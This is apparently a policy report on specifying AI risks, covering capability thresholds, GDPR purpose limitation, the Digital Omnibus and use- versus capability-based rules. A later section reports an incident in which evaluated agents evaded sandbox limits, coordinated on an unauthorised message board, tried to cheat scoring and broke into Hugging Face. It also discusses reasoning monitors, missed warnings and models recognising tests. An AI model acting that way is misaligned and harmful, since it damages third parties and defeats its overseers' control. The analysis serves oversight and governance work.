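The forum model can find software vulnerabilities without help, so a threshold for cyberattacks might apply to it. OpenAI's High level also requires a model to exploit flaws or automate whole attacks, so the developer would have to test whether its model can turn the flaws it finds into working attacks.

The developer may not have a legal duty to test for dangerous abilities. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is enough for the European Commission to treat it as a general-purpose model, but only about a fortieth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher than the AI Act's. Unless the Commission decides that the model poses systemic risk anyway, the developer can sell it without the testing that Article 55 requires for such models.

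OpenAI's five criteria illustrate why a capability threshold probably wouldn't cover inferring people's age or health, even if a much larger developer had trained the model.

| Criterion | Finding and exploiting flaws | Inferring private traits |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible route to severe harm | Yes, for example through attacks on power grids | Hard to identify |
| Measurable | Yes | Yes, with texts by people whose traits are known |
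| Severe | Yes | Probably not, as OpenAI defines it |
| New | Yes, if it replaces scarce experts | Partly, since researchers could already infer some traits |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Often | Sometimes, since a revealed illness cannot be made secret again |

The legal definitions are broader but do not clearly change the result. OpenAI's governance framework sets a much lower threshold for harm than the company's own policy. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An insurer that uses the model to refuse cover to 100,000 people with depression harms all of them, but no single incident comes near that threshold.

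The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which include privacy, so a provider could identify large-scale trait inference as a systemic risk even though it is not one of the Code's four compulsory risks. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models can probably infer some traits too. Data protection law remains more useful for protecting the people who wrote the forum posts.

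### Tests that become too easy or already known

A test loses much of its value once every new model passes it. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had retired both tests it had used to identify the High level for cyberattacks, because scores had reached the maximum. Such a test can still show that a model is above the High level, but not how close it is to the Critical level.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was too high because the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and completed the attack using a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and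 discovered two flaws that nobody had reported, which largely confirmed the conclusion drawn from the first score.

Building fresh tests is a good answer to this problem, but it takes constant work. OpenAI now also uses unpublished laboratory results in its biology tests, so that a model can't have read the answers. It admits that deciding what score on these tests should count as dangerous is difficult, and it based its preliminary cutoffs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

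### Weak elicitation

Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model gets no marks when it refuses a dangerous question. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, but that range includes the warning level, so OpenAI could not use the lower score to rule out danger. It treats Astra as having reached the High level for biology.

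Counting refusals as correct is cautious, and OpenAI also tests versions of its models that rarely refuse. Neither method accounts for tools and techniques that people invent after the tests, so OpenAI treats the result of any one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

### Margins and repeated testing

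Developers respond to these problems mainly by acting before they are certain. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its August announcement about Astra followed this approach and gave it more than three weeks to strengthen safeguards before it confirmed the result. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. If progress speeds up, Google may move the alert thresholds or test more often.

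The longer the time between tests, the larger the margin has to be. Suppose a dangerous skill doubled every 3.6 months, as METR found for the length of software tasks that models can complete. A developer that tested every six months would need a margin of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2 times the current level. If it tested every month, about 1.2 times would be enough. This assumes steady growth, but a skill that depends on many steps all succeeding can improve much more suddenly.

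Margins can also delay useful models, and strict safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its protections for Astra would at first be more inconvenient than it ultimately intended, including for people trying to defend their own systems.

### Capabilities nobody listed

A safety margin doesn't help with an ability that isn't on the list. Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the company as saying that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements.

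In this case, Anthropic noticed a risk and acted on it although none of its thresholds required it to, so an incomplete list of thresholds need not lead to a careless release. But because this restraint was voluntary, a company under more commercial pressure could have released a similar model and truthfully said that it had followed its policy.

Developers can reduce this gap by looking for unknown dangers as well as measuring known ones. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to list foreseeable uses and misuses, and to have people attack and probe the model to discover dangerous abilities that appeared during training. It also recommends tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI, by contrast, lists only capabilities that tests can measure, although it studies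 some of the others separately. Google continues to look for new areas of severe risk and reviews its framework at least once a year. At the rate METR measured, however, the length of task a model can handle would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

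## Proposals to change the requirement

Once a model contains no personal data, the purpose its developer stated under the GDPR no longer restricts how anyone uses it. This worries people who expect companies to reuse models in harmful ways. Developers, by contrast, complain that the law makes training too hard to justify. A philosopher and a legal scholar have proposed attaching the purpose to the model, so that it binds later users. EU legislators are negotiating amendments to the GDPR that would make training easier to justify. A third approach, based on US medical device law, would be to let developers update their statements of purpose under rules fixed beforehand.

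### A purpose that stays with the model

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, gives the example of a hospital whose researchers collect voice recordings and medical records from psychiatric patients who want to help improve treatment. The researchers train a model that detects depression or anxiety from a person's voice, and both the data and the finished model are anonymous. The hospital could then give an insurer the model to run on applicants' phone calls, or the anonymised data to train its own model. The GDPR prevents neither transfer, because it does not apply to anonymous data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that UK Biobank, a medical research database, has shared anonymised data with insurers.

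The GDPR applies once the insurer analyses a particular applicant's voice, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this is too late. Applicants often have to consent or go without insurance. Individual violations are hard to prove and rarely reach a court. The patients' decision to take part can also affect applicants who were never patients at the hospital and had no say in it.

Their solution is purpose limitation for models. Nobody could train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data were collected. The procedure would work as follows:

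1. Before training, the developer states the model's purpose and checks that it matches the purpose for which the data were collected. If the data came from somebody else, the developer has to trace their original purpose, even if they are now anonymous.
2. The developer assesses what else people could use the model for, including uses it does not intend.
3. If any of these uses is high-risk, the developer registers the model in a public database. This would cover models that people could use for anything listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment.
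4. A developer that wants to publish the parameters of a registered model waits for a regulator's decision. The regulator may instead require the developer to host the model and control who has access.
5. Anyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model has to keep to its stated purpose.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want these rules to apply to general-purpose models too, whatever their size. They criticise the AI Act for presuming systemic risk only when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, since smaller models can also discriminate or invade privacy. They also argue that the Act's exemptions for open-source models encourage developers to publish models whose reuse nobody can control. But their sample purpose, "medical care", suits a model with one field of use and gives little guidance to a developer whose model also translates novels and writes software.

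The proposal's effect on the forum model depends on how strictly one reads it. The basic definition limits a model to the purposes for which its data were collected, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also refer to later uses "compatible" with those purposes. The table covers the case where the model is anonymous and the developer published only its original notice, which mentioned answering questions, translating, summarising and writing code.

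| Use of the forum model | GDPR today | Proposal, read strictly | Proposal, with compatible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop answers customers' questions | Covers only the customers' data | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company checks its software for flaws | Usually does not apply | Probably prohibited | Allowed |
| An insurer infers applicants' illnesses | Covers only the applicants' data | Prohibited | Prohibited |

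The proposal would improve on the GDPR in the insurer's case because it would stop the insurer from using the model in this way even if applicants consented. It would also cover a model trained only on data about chemicals, which the GDPR does not cover.

However, a developer could avoid most of these restrictions by writing a longer list. If the forum developer's stated purpose were to help users with any lawful task, the rule would exclude very little. Registration would still work, because it depends on what people could do with the model, whatever its stated purpose. But almost any language model can rank CVs, so nearly all would be in the database, and the regulator would need another way to decide which ones deserve attention.

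Developers cannot see what people do with their copies of a published model, so published models raise the same enforcement problem as licences that restrict use. A statute would at least bind people who never agreed to a licence. Hosted access would give the developer more control, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would still let independent researchers examine the model, but those researchers would then depend on the company they are examining.

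The proposal could also prevent useful discoveries from being used. Suppose the hospital finds that its model can detect early Parkinson's disease. It could use this ability if its stated purpose were "medical care", but probably not if it were "psychiatric diagnosis", so hospitals would have a reason to choose vague wording. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that purpose limitation promotes research overall, because patients volunteer their data more readily if they trust that it will serve the agreed purpose. This is a good argument for hospitals, but it does not apply to scraping, which collects data without asking people to volunteer it.

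The rule on tracing data would favour scrapers in another way. A developer that buys an anonymised archive from a forum's owner gets data that was collected to run the forum, and training a commercial chatbot does not match that purpose. But a developer that scrapes the same posts collects them itself, so it can choose the purpose. The GDPR's compatibility test has the same weakness.

The AI Act has since closed part of the gap. From December 2027, providers of AI systems that price life or health insurance will have to document the original purpose of any personal data used in training. But the Act does not require the new use to match that purpose, so an insurer that follows the rules could still use the hospital's model.

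### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. It is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The text is 179 pages long, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

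The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that controllers may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. It would keep the balancing test and add an unconditional right to object. Under the current Article 21, a controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons.

The Council changed its position on this article twice in six months. In April, its presidency deleted the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI, that several governments wanted the GDPR to stay neutral about technology, and that an unconditional right to object might be difficult to implement. In June, the presidency preferred to mention AI only in a recital because it feared that a special article might prejudge the balancing test (Council of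 the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). The October text includes an article again, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test still applies because it is part of the legal basis that the article refers to.

The two texts also define scientific research differently. Wyber quotes the Commission's definition, which includes technological development and demonstration. Research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards, but it may serve a commercial interest. In April, the Council of the EU added independence, a systematic method, transparency and verifiable results, drawing on the EDPB's draft research factors. Science Europe welcomed the progress in the October mandate but still wants clearer recognition of basic, exploratory and reproducibility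 research.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Article 88c | Article 88bis |
| Right to object to AI processing | Unconditional | The ordinary right under Article 21 |
| Sensitive data in AI development | Permitted with safeguards | Only incidental and residual data, which the developer must delete if it finds them |
| Definition of personal data | Depends more on who holds the data | Wording unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |
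| Definition of research | Broad, and expressly allows commercial aims | Adds independence and verifiability (April draft) |
| Reuse for research | Compatible, independently of Article 6(4) | Compatible, with no further test (April and June drafts) |

Cornelißen reports that if a developer cannot technically delete sensitive data, the Council would require it to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The forum developer would gain little from this because it deliberately chose forums about illness.

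### Reactions to the Omnibus

In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion, summarised in the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They saw no need for an article on legitimate interests for AI. If legislators kept one, the two bodies wanted more transparency, and clarity about the balancing test and the right to object. They supported a common definition of research but opposed changing the definition of personal data.

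The privacy group noyb (2026) attacked the Council's position much more strongly in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*. The group argues that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even for chats and social media posts from decades ago. It also says the Council's safeguards only repeat duties the GDPR already imposes.

The first criticism overstates the effect of the article. Companies could rely on legitimate interests, but those interests would still have to pass the existing test. Courts might well read a special article as a sign that AI companies should usually win, though, as the Council of the EU feared in June. The second criticism is largely correct, because the Council's text drops the unconditional right to object, which would have been a new right.

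Supporters expect lower costs and more innovation. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, says the changes will make European businesses more competitive. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomes the research provision because it removes a hurdle to reusing data while keeping safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

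Some people who favour reform think the Council has weakened it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that much of the reform had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding law. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reports that even the Commission feared the June draft would harm simplification and legal certainty. The return of the AI article in October answers part of this complaint, but it mostly confirms what regulators already accept.

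The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to adopt one in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Wyber reports that the two lead negotiators first left the Commission's definition of research largely in place, then proposed opposing versions. The version from Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, follows the OECD's approach to research and development. Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, would limit the definition to independent work in the public interest. Some other amendments would expressly count AI training as research, while others would expressly exclude it.

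### What would remain of the duty to state a purpose

A developer would still have to specify its purpose before collecting personal data, because none of the reported changes removes the first half of Article 5(1)(b). Article 88bis would help the forum developer establish a legal basis for using the posts, but the developer would still have to say what it was using them for. "Development of a generative AI model" would be as vague as before. The developer would also still have to inform people and limit the data to what its purpose required.

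Companies that reuse old data for commercial training would still have to apply the compatibility test. Article 88bis, as reported, concerns only the legal basis and does not declare AI training compatible with every earlier purpose. A social network that wanted to train a chatbot on posts from 2011 would therefore have to compare that purpose with the one for which it collected the posts. It might wrongly conclude that it can skip this step, because the Cologne court assessed Meta's training under legitimate interests without applying the compatibility test. A sentence in Article 88bis stating that Article 6(4) still applies would prevent this misunderstanding.

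The test would not apply if the training counted as scientific research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the Commission's wording on compatibility weakens purpose limitation, especially when combined with its broad definition of research. The definition matters more for purpose limitation than the wording on compatibility or the article on AI. The EDPB already accepts that genuine researchers do not need to run the test, and under the Commission's definition, a social network could argue that training a large model applies existing knowledge in a new way and benefits society. If a regulator agreed, the network could use the old posts without comparing purposes. The Council's requirements of independence and verifiable results would make this much harder to argue.

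The Council's new article on pseudonymised data might also exempt some developers from the duty. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. A developer that bought a table of coded purchase records might therefore not need to state a purpose. It is harder to hide who wrote a forum post, because an author who describes her illness, job and town may be identifiable even without her username.

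### Changes approved in advance

The Omnibus does little for a developer that honestly states its model's purpose and then finds that the model can do something else. Medical device makers have a similar problem, because software that learns from new data may need to change after it goes on sale. A significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer make certain changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

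Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is getting worse, and it expects to reduce false alarms by retraining the software on new data. The procedure has six steps:

1. In its application to sell the device, the company describes each change it plans to make.
2. It adds a protocol that explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The protocol fixes the results that the new version must achieve, such as fewer false alarms without missing more patients in danger.
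3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. When the company makes a planned change, it follows the protocol and records the results. If the new version passes, the company can release it and tell users what has changed. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan.
6. If the company wants to make a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply, and it may need a new application.

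The device must also stay within its intended use. The company may improve the warnings for nurses, but it cannot use the plan to turn its product into software that diagnoses cancer. A change control plan therefore covers only improvements that the manufacturer has foreseen, so it does not give the developer of a general-purpose model the procedure it needs for unexpected abilities.

### An updatable purpose statement

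The scheme below extends the FDA's approach, by analogy, to data protection. Both involve agreeing on a procedure in advance, but this scheme covers discoveries as well as planned changes.

| Element | FDA plan | Updatable purpose statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The device's intended use | The purposes in the original statement |
| Trigger | A planned change | A newly found ability |
| Deadline | The manufacturer chooses when to make the change | One month to publish, and always before use |
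| Test | Performance targets set in advance | Compatibility with the original purposes |
| Notice | Information for users of the device | A public update, and direct notice where possible |
| Outside review | Before the device goes on sale | Normally afterwards |

The developer would publish the procedure with its original statement, before collecting any data. The statement would still have to include every ability the developer could reasonably foresee, so that no developer could publish a vague one and promise to fill in the rest later.

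A developer would have to issue an update when a test or a credible outside report showed that the model had an unlisted ability that could seriously affect people. Where possible, the developer would set measurable thresholds in advance, such as twice the accuracy expected by chance. Suppose that one forum author in 20 has diabetes, and the model picks out 100 authors as probably diabetic. Chance would give five correct picks, so if 30 of them have diabetes, the model has done six times better than chance and the developer would have to update. Outside reports have to count because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by not testing. A harmless unlisted ability, such as guessing which recipe a cook will try next, would not require an update.

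One month is a reasonable deadline for publishing an update, since Article 14 of the GDPR gives organisations up to a month to inform people when they obtain personal data from another source. Some discoveries need a faster response. If the developer found that the forum model could break into common software, it could tell the regulator within 72 hours, the GDPR's limit for reporting a data breach, and delay publishing details that might help attackers.

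The developer would run a fresh compatibility test only if it wanted to offer the ability as a service. Otherwise, it would list the ability in the update as a risk. The forum developer could probably add software checks as a new purpose, but would list health inference only as a risk.

Each new purpose would have to be compatible with the original statement, not just with its latest version. Otherwise, a developer could move from writing code to checking code, then to rating the programmers who wrote it, and finally to rating job applicants. Each step looks small, but rating job applicants has little to do with writing code. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier similarly criticize the GDPR, arguing that repeated reuse weakens purpose limitation because each new purpose only has to be compatible.

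**Notice to individuals.** The developer would publish a dated update and keep the older versions online. It could email its chatbot users and business customers, and ask the forums to show their members a notice. People would then need time to object before a new use began. If the developer took the full month to publish and then gave people six weeks to object, roughly what Meta allowed its users, it could start selling the security service about 72 days after the discovery.

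Notice would come too late to give the forum authors much control, because the model would already have learned from their posts. The update would be more useful to people about to type something into the chatbot and to companies deciding whether to build on the model.

Current law already contains parts of this scheme, but it doesn't require a developer to announce a newly discovered ability if the developer adopts no new purpose. The scheme would add that duty, which matters because a customer may use the ability even if the developer never does.

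To extend the compatibility test to anonymous models, legislators would have to combine the scheme with a rule like Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's.

Data protection authorities could not realistically copy the FDA, which approves plans for AI medical devices in advance, because far more organisations process personal data than sell such devices. Article 36 of the GDPR offers a narrower option. It requires a controller to consult the regulator before processing if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Regulators could review plans in those cases and check a sample of the others. A developer with an unreviewed plan would have to decide for itself whether a discovery was serious enough to announce, so the scheme would depend heavily on clear triggers for an announcement and on outsiders who test the model.

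## Which form of specification controls alignment-relevant risks better

With an updatable purpose statement, people would learn sooner what a model can do, but the model would be no safer. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The relevant risks here are that a model acts against those intentions or gives somebody a dangerous ability. Developers and legislators can try to control these risks in advance by specifying what a model can do or what people may use it for.

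### Control over data and control over risk

Purpose limitation protects the people whose data a controller collects. A woman who wrote about her depression on a forum can find out why a company wants her posts, object, and hold the company to the purpose it stated. But a dangerous model often puts other people at risk. If an attacker uses a model trained on forum posts to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients may never have posted on any of those forums, so they would have no data to erase or processing to object to.

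A company can also achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. If it trains a harmless translation model on private messages it had no right to use, it takes away people's control over their data without endangering anyone. A model trained only on computer code can be dangerous without violating anyone's privacy.

Detecting misuse sometimes conflicts with protecting personal data. A developer looking for misuse wants to read conversations and keep records for months in case a pattern emerges, while data protection law pushes it to collect little and delete early. The developer can partly resolve this by stating misuse detection as a separate purpose with its own retention period. But a purpose statement cannot replace the test results a regulator needs to judge whether a model is dangerous.

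### The argument for regulating uses

The same mistake can matter much more in one use of a model than in another. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) give the example of a model that occasionally summarises documents wrongly. This matters little to someone reading about a film, but could matter a great deal to someone relying on the summary of a contract. They conclude that the use should determine which risks an organisation considers. A single limit on errors would be too strict for film reviews or too lax for contracts.

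Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about legislation in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Programs that assess job applicants and programs that assess borrowers both help make decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and explanation can cover them. But a general-purpose model might write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code. These uses raise concerns about unsuitable content, confidential information and security flaws, which have little in common. A rule for the whole model has to ignore the details that make each use risky, so legislators have to rely on technical features such as the model's size, and their rules become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

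Companies can also avoid a rule based on a technical definition by switching to a technique it doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues describe how EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random and may be just as risky. A rule based on consequences would have covered these methods too.

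This criticism is most convincing against thresholds based on training computation. It is weaker against thresholds like OpenAI's for cyberattacks, because the ability to break into well-defended systems without help is closely connected to a particular harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the UK, also rejects the idea that governments must choose between regulating a technology and regulating its uses. It gives the example of medicine, where a drug company has to show that a drug is safe enough to sell and doctors still have to prescribe it properly.

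### The argument for regulating capabilities

Laws about use generally apply after someone has chosen a use, and often after the harm has occurred. That is acceptable if a bank wrongly refuses a loan, because a court can order compensation, but much less acceptable if someone releases a dangerous virus.

Even moderate harms can become unmanageable if they happen quickly enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If each case took an investigator 20 hours, one day's frauds would take 200,000 hours to investigate, or a full day's work from 25,000 people. Ball still expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI, but thinks it unjust for the police to do all of this work while the developer does nothing.

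Developers also have tools that their customers lack. *From Turing to Tomorrow* mentions changing the training data and teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Every product built on a model inherits its dangerous abilities, which, as Schwab and colleagues note, a regulator can't see by examining any single product.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that an ability is only one of the things a person needs to cause harm. For example, Wang and colleagues argue that someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs biological materials, equipment and a laboratory, and governments can control access to these. The argument is persuasive for biology but much less so for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need little besides the model and a computer.

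Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology itself if other rules are demonstrably impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the rule. A duty to test the model and restrict access to it is easier to justify than a ban, because people defending computer systems need the same ability.

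The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Use-based rules suit harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring, while capability-based rules suit harms that are too severe or too fast to address only after someone declares a use. Most alignment-relevant risks are of the second kind.

### Five cases compared

| Case | What to specify | Who would notice, and when | What could still be done | Better form |
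|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses a dangerous capability | The capability, its safeguards and the prohibited use | The developer, during or after the misuse | Close the account and warn victims | Capability for severe harm, use for other harm |
| A capability comes to light after release | Dangerous levels and a duty to retest | Customers or researchers, perhaps months later | Add safeguards or withdraw a hosted model | Capability |
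| A model acts outside its task | The task, its limits, and monitoring suited to the model's capability | Monitors within hours, or else the victim | Stop the model and repair the damage | Capability, together with a clear task |
| Only the developer uses the model | Dangerous levels that apply before release | The developer, unless harm spreads outside | Pause training or restrict access | Capability |
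| The developer publishes the parameters | Dangerous levels that rule out publication | Victims, journalists or researchers, often after harm | Strengthen defences and prosecute users, but not recall copies | Capability before publication, use afterwards |

### A user misuses a dangerous capability

Usage policies already prohibit attacks on computer systems, but the state-backed group that misused Claude Code in 2025 lied about what it was doing. A prohibition gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it will not deter someone planning a serious crime. A capability threshold is more useful because it requires the developer to have filters and access restrictions ready before the attacker opens an account.

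The developer still has to watch how people use the model, because its capability is the same whether the user is a security engineer or a thief.

Use-based rules are better for less extreme harms. A threshold based on the ability to rank job applicants, for example, would cover nearly every language model. An employer that ranks applicants unfairly is usually easy to identify, and a court can order it to stop.

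### A capability comes to light after release

Developers can't test everything that outsiders might add to a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes three ways in which a model's performance can improve without any change to the model. Someone can give it more computation while it runs, build better software around it, or combine it with something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. The developer can experiment with more computation and better software, but it can't test the model with information it doesn't have.

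Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what somebody with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of what the model can do at most. For example, a developer might test whether a criminal gang with $10,000 and a month could use its model to disable a hospital's computers. This narrower question is easier to answer, but the answer goes out of date. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If the attack costs $100,000 today, the gang can't afford it, but at that rate it could a year later. The threshold therefore needs a date for the next test as well as a level.

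Use-based specification has one advantage, which is that a short list of *permitted* uses excludes even abilities that nobody has discovered. If a clinic allows its staff to use a model only to book appointments, the clinic doesn't need to know that the model can also find software flaws. But providers of general-purpose chatbots usually allow any use they have not prohibited, so people may use a newly found ability until the provider notices it and changes the policy.

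Capability-based specification is better for a general-purpose chatbot, provided that the developer must retest the model after release and act on credible reports from outsiders. A developer that hosts the model can still add filters or withdraw it, but this does not undo harm that has already occurred.

### A model acts outside its task

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI had specified the task and its limits. The agents were supposed to solve a set of exercises separately, without open access to the internet.

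According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions, communicated with each other, and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' motives. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them unsolvable exercises. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and some continued after recognising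 that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI reports that others refused to take part.

The numbers are approximate because METR had to analyse more than a thousand very long records with AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, and because some of the activity was missing from its data. But OpenAI's own account supports the main finding that the agents departed from a task OpenAI had clearly specified.

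The specification made the breach recognisable, even to some of the agents, but did not prevent it. The breach also shows a gap in use-based rules. OpenAI was using the agents for a security test, which is an acceptable use, and nobody there had chosen to use them to attack Hugging Face. A regulator that considered only the declared or chosen use would have found nothing wrong until the agents left the test environment.

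Capability-based specification would have worked better if OpenAI had applied it to its own tests. OpenAI knew that these models were skilled at hacking, but it deliberately ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards it used for customers. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. It also estimated that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack.

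OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. The model's capability determines how closely OpenAI watches it, and the task determines what the monitors count as a departure from it. A capability threshold is not enough by itself, because a more capable model may behave better, as Astra did in OpenAI's later tests.

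Monitoring also fails if nobody acts on what it finds. An internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that the agents were using a message board and the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI investigated after its own security alert on 19 July.

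A useful specification would therefore also state who must stop the model and how quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Such behaviour has occurred at several AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten of its evaluation runs.

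### Only the developer uses the model

Rules about use often apply only when a company sells or supplies something, and it is disputed how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", but added a week later that it had never intended to release the model. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered it.

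A capability threshold can apply during development. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed the growth of its models, paused some training, and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI was responding both to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, so it is hard to know how much it would have done because of the threshold alone. But the threshold at least gave OpenAI a reason to act before it had a product to sell.

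The main weakness is that outsiders cannot see what is happening. Ball proposes regulating the company instead of each model, so the rules would cover internal models, research practices and safety procedures. This would also avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one. However, the regulator would need the power to intervene, and Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings.

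A reporting duty can also leave a gap for incidents that arise from testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. The bill cites the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only certain serious events, and only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that the attack arose from a structured test and didn't have to be reported. That argument might fail because Hugging Face was not part of the test, but Congress could settle the point by requiring a report whenever a test affects somebody else's systems.

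### The developer publishes the parameters

Capability-based specification is most likely to prevent harm when it is applied before a model is published, while the developer can still withhold the parameters. After publication, a use-based law can punish someone who misuses a copy, if the police can find that person. Ball notes that malicious users can also remove a published model's safeguards, often with very little computation.

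Refusing to publish models also has drawbacks. In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed the extra risk. Hugging Face used open-source models to contain the July attack and reconstruct what had happened. A threshold that blocked the publication of every model that helps with hacking would deprive defenders of useful tools. The threshold should therefore cover only abilities that could cause severe harm, and testers should consider what a user could do after removing the safeguards.

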